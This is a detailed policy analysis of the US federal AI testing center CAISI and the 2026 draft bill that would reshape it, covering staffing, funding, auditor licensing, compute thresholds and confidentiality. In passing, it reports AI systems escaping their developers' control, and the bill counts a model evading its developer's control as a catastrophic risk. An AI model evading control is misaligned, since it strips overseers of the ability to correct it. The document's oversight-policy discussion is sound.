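The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it had met its August 1 deadline, but that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Wang (2026) added in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics and start date were also secret. More than a month later, the administration had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models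 remains hidden*.

The Japanese trade site クラウド Watch reported in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) that the review excludes open-weight models. This is a considerable gap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add filters if someone discovers a problem, but can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. If anything, the case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models.

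Secrecy about the tests is defensible, but secrecy about basic facts, such as when the reviews begin, is harder to justify. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the framework has changed how any company releases its models. Senator Bernie Sanders had objected from the start that the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", in a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join another voluntary pact and practice "tremendous self-policing". According to the Associated Press, his administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do.

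### Staff, leadership and independence

CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November. By late October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

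The Associated Press called the center "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff. Its allocation of $10 million a year would pay for 40 people if each cost $250,000 with benefits and overheads, but that would leave nothing for computing, a major expense in testing AI models. The British institute that worked with CAISI on Kimi K3 has about eight times the budget. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

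CAISI can do more with a small staff by having outside companies build the tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the center that began in February 2025. It has 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as having a potentially harmful use.

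Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could build similar tests for any field the government chose. He also argued that governments need their own tests, with questions that models have never seen. Using Scale's tests addresses part of the complaint about CAISI's size, but it makes the center more dependent on industry in another way, since Scale also sells testing services to private companies. Fenkell replied that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself. To do that, the center would still need enough experts of its own to recognize a bad test.

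More recently, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this area. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center.

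There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But in August members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in November the Associated Press found that it still wasn't publishing its research. On November 24 the news featured on the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from July.

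The center still issues guidance. By early December, NIST had announced practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. It was also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. This guidance is much closer to the standards work that Kratsios said in January he preferred.

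## The center as the June 2026 draft would set it up

The June draft would require the center to write standards and test models. It would authorize ten times the center's fiscal 2026 budget, but the center's legal basis would expire after three years.

The draft has four titles, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* goes through in order:

- Title I, on frontier AI, would establish the center, impose duties on developers of the most advanced models and preempt state laws on AI development.
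- Title II, on the workforce, would create grants for AI education, improve labor statistics and make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.
- Title III, on cybersecurity, would mainly extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035.
- Title IV, on research and international cooperation, would set up shared facilities for testing AI systems and give researchers a national pool of computing power and data.

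### Starting the center

Section 102 of the draft, about 20 pages long, covers the center. It would add section 5304 to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a law on federal AI research. The commerce secretary would have 60 days from enactment to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In doing so, the secretary would have to consult the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security, and any other agency heads the commerce secretary thought appropriate.

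The secretary would then have three months to appoint a director, so the post might stay empty for about five months after enactment. The Senate would have no vote on the appointment. The draft sets no qualifications, term of office or grounds for dismissal, so the secretary could presumably remove a director at any time. These terms would not have prevented the rapid turnover of directors in 2026.

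Section 5304 does not mention the existing office. The secretary would presumably declare that office the new center, but no clause transfers its staff or its testing agreements with developers.

It is also unclear whether the center would stay in NIST. The draft would require the secretary to establish a center but doesn't place it in any agency. The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the separate bill on the center (H.R. 9363), would put it inside NIST as introduced. The June draft has the director work with "laboratories and other organizations" of NIST, which suggests that the center would be one of them. But the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists NIST among the bodies CAISI would collaborate with, which suggests that the center would be outside NIST. Under the current wording, a secretary could probably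 move the center to another part of the department without asking Congress, which a statute could have prevented.

### The 27 duties

The director would have 27 duties, lettered (A) to (AA). Many overlap, partly because 18 come almost word for word from Cantwell and Young's Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The duties fall roughly into six groups, although several could go in more than one.

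| Kind of work | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AI systems | B, F, G, Y | Assess American and foreign systems, including security flaws that could come with adopting a foreign one |
| Security guidance | A, H, I, P, Q | Develop voluntary standards for protecting models against tampering, jailbreaks and hidden instructions |
| Test methods and technical standards | C, E, J–M, O, S, V, W | Catalog the tests that companies and universities use, and check whether they work |
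| Tracking AI progress | D, T | Compare American and foreign progress toward milestones in advanced AI |
| Advice and help for government | N, R, U, Z, AA | Advise the president on the safety and security of advanced systems |
| Licensing auditors | X | License private auditors of large AI developers, and suspend or revoke the licenses of those that break the rules |

Some of the duties have little to do with testing or standards. The director would have to keep a list of occupations for which the country should train more people, for example, and look into how the government could use AI against fraud.

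The list would reverse parts of Lutnick's 2025 reorganization, though it would not restore the work on discrimination. Duty (K) would bring back the work on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, which had been dropped from the center's mission. Three other duties would involve working with allies or in international forums, much as AISI was supposed to do.

Duty (B), which matters most for the choice between standards and testing, requires the director to evaluate AI systems developed in the United States as well as those of foreign competitors. A secretary who thought the government paid too much attention to frontier models, as Kratsios did in January, could not lawfully end the testing altogether. But the duty sets no schedule or minimum number of evaluations and doesn't specify frontier models, so a few small evaluations a year would arguably satisfy it.

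The director would also not have to publish the center's evaluations of particular models, though the draft does require publication of some security guidance and periodic summaries of what auditors find. CAISI could therefore have stopped publishing evaluations after July 2026 even if the draft had been law. Congress would get somewhat more information than the public, because each year the director would have to send two committees a report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, and on any new AI abilities that could affect national security.

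The text Obernolte and Trahan released has several drafting errors that affect the duties. One clause requires the director to consult the intelligence agencies and others when conducting evaluations "under paragraph (1)(C)", but (C) is about international standards, and the evaluations are in (B). Another defines "foreign adversary", but the duties instead use "foreign competitor", which the section doesn't define and which could include companies in allied countries. A late change of wording may have caused this, since one duty copied from the Senate bill has "competitor" where the original had "adversaries". Another duty mentions "competitive robustness", probably in place of "adversarial robustness", a model's ability to withstand attacks.

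### Could the center demand a model?

Duty (F) covers assessing AI systems and developing guidance on their secure use. It is the only duty that mentions "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", a phrase that comes from the Senate bill. The main testing duty, (B), has no such limit, so a reader might conclude that the center could insist on access when carrying it out.

A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress before it can force a company to hand something over, and section 5304 grants no such authority. The director could not subpoena a model, and a developer that refused to supply one would face no penalty under the section. Testing before release would still depend on voluntary agreements like those CAISI has now.

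The draft does require large AI developers to grant access, but to private auditors. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each of these companies would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the center and give the auditors access to its records, staff and systems.

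The center's director could ask for the full audit report and its supporting material, and could order an extra audit to check earlier findings. The supporting material might include test results, but probably not the model itself. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the draft gives no federal agency a veto, so the center could not stop a release.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the draft, explains why private auditors might do this work instead of CAISI. It argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, so the science has to develop quickly. Trahan's office similarly considers private organizations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

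This is a good reason to have several testers, but a weaker one for giving government testers less access than the firms they license. The director would have to judge whether each auditor's methods were adequate, which would be easier if the center's own staff could try those methods on the same models.

### Protection for what companies share

Because the center would still need companies to cooperate, the draft would protect information it receives from companies, nonprofits and consortia that have shown they can develop or evaluate advanced AI systems. Anything they shared with the center in the course of its duties would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The center could publish the information only with the provider's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned,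 a restriction much like the one in Obernolte's 2024 bill.

The clause leaves unclear whether it covers the center's own findings. Suppose a developer lends CAISI an early model, and tests show that the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the clause covers only the model the developer supplied, CAISI could publish a warning. If it also covers the results of CAISI's tests, CAISI would need the developer's permission to publish one, and no regulator could act on what the tests found.

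The restriction would also limit the "regulatory toolbox" that Obernolte wants the center to build. CAISI could teach the FDA how to test an AI system in a medical device, but it could not give the FDA a developer's confidential data to use in regulating that developer's product.

The protection may also conflict with the audits. An IVO is a private organization that can evaluate advanced AI, so the protection may apply to the reports it sends to the center. Yet duty (X) requires the director to refer matters arising from those reports to the attorney general for enforcement. A court would probably let this specific instruction override the general ban, but a developer facing a penalty could argue otherwise. A sentence excluding audit reports from the clause would remove the conflict.

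### Staff and access to the White House

The secretary could hire scientists, engineers and other professionals for the center without following the usual federal rules on appointments and pay. Their basic pay could be as high as the vice president's salary, which is above the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. The draft would set no limit on the number of these appointments, whereas H.R. 9363, as introduced, would allow only 15.

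This would help with the recruitment problem that Kratsios described in July, but it probably wouldn't solve it.

The White House would also have to include the director in any process it convened among federal agencies on AI policy. The director could send assessments and recommendations to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy without going through the commerce secretary.

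That would be a much larger role than the minor one Trump's June order on reviewing frontier models gave Commerce. But the guarantee might not have changed Commerce's role under that order, because it covers only processes convened by the Executive Office of the President. The Treasury and the NSA, which helped lead the work on the framework, are not part of that office.

Direct access would help the center get warnings to senior officials but would do little to protect it from pressure, which became a concern after former officials described informal reporting to the White House. The director would still depend on the commerce secretary for the job, and no clause bars officials from changing or suppressing the center's findings.

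### Money from Congress and from the industry

The draft authorizes $100 million for the center in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. Trahan, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, called this a tenfold increase from $15 million, which her office gives as the current appropriation. The new amount is less than seven times $15 million, but it is ten times the $10 million that CAISI received for fiscal 2026.

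Besides testing, the money would have to cover the center's work on the developers' safety reports and on the auditors, for whom the director would have to write licensing regulations. CAISI has never made binding rules, and H.R. 9363, as introduced, would expressly deny it the power to do so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, expected $100 million to cover the center's forecast costs with a generous margin, but did not estimate those costs. The margin would depend heavily on how much computing power the tests used.

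Trahan acknowledged that she and Obernolte would still "have to get the appropriations to match". Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican supporter of the draft, said in the announcement from Obernolte's office that he was already securing more money for the center in the fiscal 2027 spending bills.

The draft would also let the director charge fees to the auditors and to large frontier developers and spend the proceeds without further approval from Congress, so the center would have income that did not depend on yearly spending bills. The fees could not exceed the center's costs, but those costs include everything the center does under section 5304. American developers could therefore, in principle, pay for evaluations of their Chinese competitors.

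Fees would give the center some protection if Congress authorized $100 million but appropriated much less. They would also make it partly dependent on the companies whose models it tests. That is less of a problem if the companies must pay regardless of what the center finds, and the draft lets the director set the fees by regulation. The director would first have to publish the proposed fees and take comments, so the income would take time to arrive.

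### The three-year limit

Subsection (i) of section 5304 would end the entire section three years after enactment. The center would then lose its basis in law, as would the director's post, the special pay and the power to charge fees. The confidentiality clause would also expire. Information companies had already handed over might still qualify for the ordinary trade-secret exemption, but the ban on using it for regulation would end.

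Two smaller changes would survive because they amend other provisions of law. One adds definitions of "AI interpretability" and "adversarial robustness" to the 2020 act. The other removes a limit of 15 on NIST's own special appointments of technical experts.

The center would have less than three years to do its work. If the secretary used the full time allowed, the director would arrive five months after enactment and have two years and seven months left. That might suit experts who planned to leave after a couple of years, but would make it harder to recruit people who wanted a career in government.

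The draft would stop a commerce secretary from closing CAISI, but only for three years. The center would then expire unless Congress renewed it, whereas CAISI has no expiry date now.

The office would not necessarily close at that point. A secretary could keep it going by executive decision, as now, as long as Congress kept funding it. But a secretary who wanted to close it could point out that Congress had set an end date and let it pass.

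Obernolte has put a time limit on the center before. His 2024 bill would have ended its provisions after six years, and H.R. 9363, as introduced, has a limit of five. The Senate bill that supplied most of the draft's list of duties has no sunset for the center. Given Obernolte's earlier bills, the draft's inclusion of a sunset is less surprising than how short it is.

Trahan told Hendrix that the three-year limit on preemption was a "forcing function" to make Congress come back and check whether the policy was working. She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, which she said Congress had never had to evaluate seriously. The same reasoning could apply to the center, because AI may change so much by 2029 that the center's duties need rewriting. Lawmakers who distrust a new authority may also find it easier to vote for one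 that expires.

The political bargain may be another reason. The duties on developers, the audits and the preemption of state laws would all end on the same day as the center, so neither party could keep its half of the deal after the other half lapsed. The audits also depend on the center, whose director licenses the auditors and receives their reports. If Congress renewed the audits but not section 5304, nobody would have the authority to run them.

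Still, the case for a sunset is weaker for a testing center than for preemption. Congress can reverse a policy on state laws quickly, but a team that can test frontier models may take years to assemble, and its members could leave as the deadline approached. The draft already requires yearly reports, so Congress could review the center's work without a sunset.

The Cato Institute, which usually favors less regulation, considered the three-year limit on most of the draft's governance provisions perhaps its greatest concern. It warned that if the provisions were not renewed, the country could lose whatever progress it had made by then. On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, Anthropic announced that the government had barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it suspended access for all customers to comply. Cato wanted a stable testing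 system partly because it saw the ban as the kind of improvised decision that such a system could replace. Companies would have less reason to rely on the system if it might disappear in three years.

The center could not count on being renewed. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information had an original term that ended in 2025. In June 2026 the law's protections were due to expire again at the end of the fiscal year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Title III of Obernolte and Trahan's draft would extend that law until 2035, about six years longer than the center.

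Neither sponsor gave a reason for the center's sunset when they released the draft. The summary and answers to frequently asked questions from Trahan's office mention the time limit on preemption but not the one on the center. Trahan also didn't bring up the center's sunset with Hendrix. She and Obernolte wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities".

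Obernolte had made much the same argument for the center in January, when he objected to each administration starting a new agency. If the draft had become law in late 2026, as Trahan hoped, the center's legal basis would have expired in December 2029, less than a year into the next president's term.

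## The reports and audits CAISI would oversee under the draft

The June draft would require the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and hire private auditors, though CAISI would still need a developer's consent to test its model. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a supporter's essay on the forum LessWrong, describes these duties as a trade for limits on state law. In July the sponsors introduced this part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

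### Which models and companies the draft covers

Under Section 101 of the draft, a general-purpose model becomes a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

The draft sorts companies that have trained such a model, or started to, by their gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with more than $50 million is a frontier developer and has some of the duties, and one with more than $500 million is a large frontier developer and has all of them. A company that has never begun training a frontier model has no duties under these sections, whatever its revenue, though Cybersecurity Dive describes large frontier developers by revenue alone.

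Affiliates' revenue counts too, though the definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it would let a large technology company avoid the duties by putting its AI laboratory in a directly owned subsidiary with little revenue of its own. A court might well reject that reading, but the sponsors could fix the definition by adding the word "directly".

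The duties are mostly about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one of these ways:

- It gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
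- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out a hacker who uses a model as a tool and directs the attack step by step. This is a considerable gap because much of CAISI's testing concerns how much a model would help such a person. The definition is broad in another respect. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy nonprofit, points out that the harm need not come from a single incident. A model that stole small sums from a million people could therefore qualify if the total passed $1 billion.

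### What counts as acceptable

Auditors would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation that the "anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both.

One way to apply this is to multiply the dollar value of each outcome by its probability, then compare the expected benefit with the expected harm. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of producing $50 billion in benefits, so its expected benefit is $40 billion. If it also has a 2% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of such a rare event well enough to be sure whether it is 2% or 10%.

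The test has some advantages over a demand for zero risk, which would probably rule out every powerful model, including one that could speed up vaccine research. But it compares total benefits with total risks, so passing it doesn't depend on whether a further precaution would be worthwhile. In the example, a $10 million safeguard that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% would reduce expected harm by $5 billion. The developer could pass the test without that safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

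The test would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. The draft doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a developer could include its customers' profits even if other people bore the risk. It also gives no method for comparing money with lives. The commerce secretary could settle some of this by regulation, because the draft allows rules on the thresholds and methods developers use to assess and reduce risk.

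### What developers would publish and report

Within a year of enactment, each large frontier developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The plan would have to explain, among other things, what level of ability the company considers dangerous, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company would have to review the plan every year and, if it made a significant change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

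Unless Commerce intervened, a company would set its own danger thresholds, but it would have to follow its plan. The Cato Institute likes this arrangement because it makes companies "show their work" while leaving them free to decide how to manage risk. If something went wrong, officials could use the written record to judge whether the company had been careless.

Smaller frontier developers would not need a framework, but they would share two other duties with the large ones.

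Under the draft, developers would publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change one. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions, any risk assessments done under the company's framework and their results, and the role of outside assessors. A developer could not knowingly mislead readers about catastrophic risk. It could remove trade secrets and material that might endanger security if it explained what kind of material it removed and why.

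The duty to publish a report applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing one. A large developer's framework would still have to cover internal use. CAISI would also have to set up a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from internal use, but the draft does not require developers to use it.

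The other shared duty is to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days of discovering them. An incident could be unauthorized access to a model's weights, a loss of control over the model or a failure of the measures meant to reduce its risks. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an incident can count even if it harmed nobody. Every successful jailbreak is arguably a failure of the risk-reduction measures, so a cautious developer might send CAISI thousands of reports, and the director would have to review them all. Commerce would probably need to define "critical safety incident" more narrowly.

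A developer would have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes this as a faster report to CAISI, but the text she and Obernolte released requires the developer to report to a law enforcement agency. The text also exempts these cases from the 15-day rule, so a developer could argue that it never had to tell CAISI about the most urgent incidents. This is probably another drafting error, since an office that studies AI failures would want to know about the worst ones.

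A developer that broke any of these rules would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The US attorney general could sue for the penalty and for a court order to comply. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could do the same.

### How the audits would work

To get a license from CAISI's director, an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to submit a plan for testing a company's safeguards, checking that the company was obeying the law, following up on problems and keeping its own methods current. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the director on licenses.

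To grant a license, the director would have to find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models reached acceptable levels of mitigation. This is a very high standard for a young science, and a strict director might license nobody. The director would also have to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified turned out to fall short. That could discourage honesty, because an IVO that discovered an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid would have to report it within seven days and might lose its license as a result.

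A large developer could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules on its IVO's access, but the IVO would have to describe any significant limits in its report. That report would go to CAISI and cover the following:

- whether the developer was following its framework and the law
- whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough for each kind of catastrophic risk
- what the developer should correct.

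Within 30 days after the audit ends, the developer would have to send CAISI its own account of the main findings and its planned response. The IVO would add a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. The public would see neither document, because the draft exempts audit reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries combining findings from many audits.

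The draft does not clearly require developers to make the corrections an IVO recommends. Section 112 would penalize developers for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, failing to keep records, and omitting the post-audit report or misrepresenting something important in it, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. Section 111 would penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework could receive two bad audits a year without facing a penalty.

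The director's regulations could specify when a developer must take corrective action, though section 112's list of penalties doesn't mention breaches of regulations. Lawsuits might give developers a stronger incentive to act. The draft lets people sue developers under ordinary state law, including for defective products, and an ignored warning from an auditor would be damaging evidence if plaintiffs could obtain it.

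An IVO could refer violations of section 112 to the US attorney general and to participating state attorneys general. DLA Piper notes that the IVO would have to refer a matter involving an imminent catastrophic risk, and the draft sets a seven-day deadline. This duty would apply only if the developer's violation of section 112 created the risk. If a developer had followed every rule and its model was still dangerous, the IVO would have to inform CAISI, but CAISI could not stop the release.

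### One company over three years

In the first year after enactment, a developer that has trained a frontier model and has annual revenue of $600 million, for example, would have to publish a report with each new frontier model. It would also have to report incidents, but CAISI would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. The center's director might not arrive until the fifth month, which would leave about a month to finish that work.

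At month 12 the company would have to publish its framework and have an IVO under contract. If its first audit took place then and the others followed every six months, it would have four audits, at months 12, 18, 24 and 30. A fifth would fall due at month 36, just as sections 111 and 112 expired. The company would have a framework in force for only two of the sections' three years.

The number of audits might be lower, because the draft requires the company to hire an IVO by month 12 but sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. An IVO that began at month 12 and reported after six months of observation would finish only three audits before month 36. This schedule might be more useful, since at month 12 there would be little evidence of how the framework worked in practice.

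CAISI could also miss the deadline. A director who arrived in month 5 would have seven months to propose licensing rules, take public comments, issue final rules and approve the first IVOs. If no IVO had a license by month 12, the company could not comply, and the draft has no provision for postponing the audits.

The duties shrink considerably for companies with less revenue, even if they have trained an equally powerful model:

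| | $600 million in revenue | $200 million | $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published framework | From month 12 | No | No |
| IVO audits by month 36 | Three or four | None | None |
| Maximum penalty for one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million, or 5% of annual revenue | $30 million, or 15% | None |

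The $200 million company's report on a new model might contain little about safety. Developers have to disclose the risk assessments they carried out under their framework, and this company would not need a framework.

The $20 million company is the more worrying case. Revenue is a poor measure of the ability to train a powerful model, because a startup can pay for computing with investors' money years before it has many customers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the comparable state laws have no $50 million floor for frontier developers. The draft's floor spares small companies some paperwork, but few of them could afford to train a frontier model, and those that could would probably be able to file an incident report.

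The draft gives no extra time to a company that becomes a large frontier developer after the deadline for publishing a framework. If the $200 million company earned $550 million in the second calendar year after enactment, for example, it would become a large frontier developer on the following January 1, when the deadline had already passed.

### Would the compute threshold catch the leading models?

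Lawmakers use computing power as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

This may already have happened. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with that figure.

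Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 were below the line, and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. According to the original post, Anthropic's figure included training after the initial run, as the draft's count does, so a different counting method would not explain the result.

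Nesov's guesses also show how little outsiders can tell about the number of operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text (token) and D is the number of tokens in its training. Before Kaplan's article, Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After the article, he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25, below the threshold.

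If Nesov is right, Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer because of Mythos and Fable, so it would need a framework and an IVO. But the framework would not have to cover the Opus models below the threshold. Anthropic could release those models without a safety report and would not have to tell CAISI if someone stole their weights. A rival whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties at all, even with billions of dollars in revenue.

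The gap would probably widen before the draft's rules expired. Nesov supposed that Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods made each operation about three times as effective. A new model of the same ability would then need about 10^26 operations, the draft's threshold. These numbers are speculative, but even a modest further improvement would make such a model exempt from the rules.

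CAISI might not know which models fall outside the reporting requirement. The draft doesn't require developers to disclose how much computing power they used, so if a model came out without a report, the center could not tell whether the developer had broken the law. IVOs could check large developers' records, but smaller developers would have no auditor. Requiring developers to disclose the figure, at least confidentially, would be an easy improvement.

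Congress could also lower the threshold. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October sets it at 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, by then a former adviser to Trump, objected that this would eventually cover much smaller startups and give the richest laboratories an advantage. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times that threshold.

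Kaplan's disclosure weakens this objection, because it suggests that some leading models used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. Obernolte and Trahan's revenue tests would weaken it further. With a threshold of 10^25 and the same tests, a startup with $40 million in revenue would have no obligations, and one with $200 million would only have to file the reports. Sacks has a point about the longer term, since computing keeps getting cheaper and any fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary models too.

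A measure of a model's ability would be a better guide to danger, but it is harder to write into law. Trump's June order relies on classified tests of hacking ability, which a company cannot run itself before it starts training. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. But it does not reflect what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, and he sees drawbacks in using it to set limits.

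CAISI's director would have to recommend updates to the definitions each year from January 2028. A document from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the commerce secretary could also make rules "updating key statutory definitions", but the draft doesn't clearly grant that power. The director's recommendations would go to Congress, and the secretary's listed powers cover what counts as a substantial modification but not the number of operations. If the draft became law at the end of 2026, only two of the director's annual reports would arrive before the rules expired, and Congress would have to pass a new law to act on either.

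### Can CAISI use what it learns?

The draft bars the use of companies' information to regulate them, but it also requires the director to refer audit findings for enforcement. These provisions are consistent only if the bar covers information companies volunteer and not information the law requires them to report. The text gives that reading some support. The bar applies to information companies provide under the center's general list of duties, while incident reports and audits come under sections 111 and 112. Section 112 also has its own exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which would be unnecessary if the general clause already protected audit reports. But the general list includes receiving audit results, so a company could argue that the bar covers those too.

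It is less clear whether incident reports would be exempt from public records requests, because section 111 has no exemption of its own. If the general clause doesn't cover them, journalists could request them, and CAISI would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold them. If the clause does cover them, a state attorney general might receive a report of stolen model weights and be unable to act on it.

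Even under the sensible reading, CAISI's tests of a voluntarily lent model could contradict the developer's public report on it. The center would then have proof of a false statement but might not be able to use it, or even to order an extra audit because of it. It would have to wait for the developer's IVO to find the same problem. Congress could let voluntary test results trigger an audit, but some developers might then stop lending their models.

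### The auditors' independence and immunity

The draft requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but the developer would choose and presumably pay it. An IVO that reported many problems could lose its client to a more lenient competitor.

thesythesis.ai, in *The Inspector*, a blog post critical of the draft, argues that it copies the model "that failed in 2008", presumably meaning the credit rating agencies whose fees came from the companies they rated. The post also argues that the skill needed to audit a frontier model is the skill needed to build one, which would make independent oversight impossible. A companion post, *The Auditor*, by thesythesis.ai, adds that every qualified examiner either came from a laboratory or could work at one.

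The argument about money is stronger than the one about skill. Testers can find a model's faults without being able to build one. Working with OpenAI, CAISI found flaws in the company's products that OpenAI's own engineers had underestimated. Former lab employees can also be good auditors if they have sold their shares and don't hope to return. But the best auditors would always have lucrative offers from the companies they examined, and the draft doesn't require them to wait before accepting one.

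CAISI's rules on conflicts of interest could address some of these problems. The draft requires IVOs to disclose their funding and check their staff for conflicts, and the director could presumably add limits on staff moving between an IVO and its clients. Anthropic's October draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the company's bill much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

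A more effective remedy would be for CAISI to assign the auditors or make companies change them every few years. The draft would already let the director order an extra audit to check earlier findings, but it doesn't require a different IVO to carry it out.

The Cato Institute warns that the industry could capture the licensing system, as often happens with government licenses. It is also concerned about independence from the government, and thinks private auditors might prevent officials from using unfounded safety claims to block companies they dislike. This protection would be limited, since the director could revoke an auditor's license and would answer to the commerce secretary.

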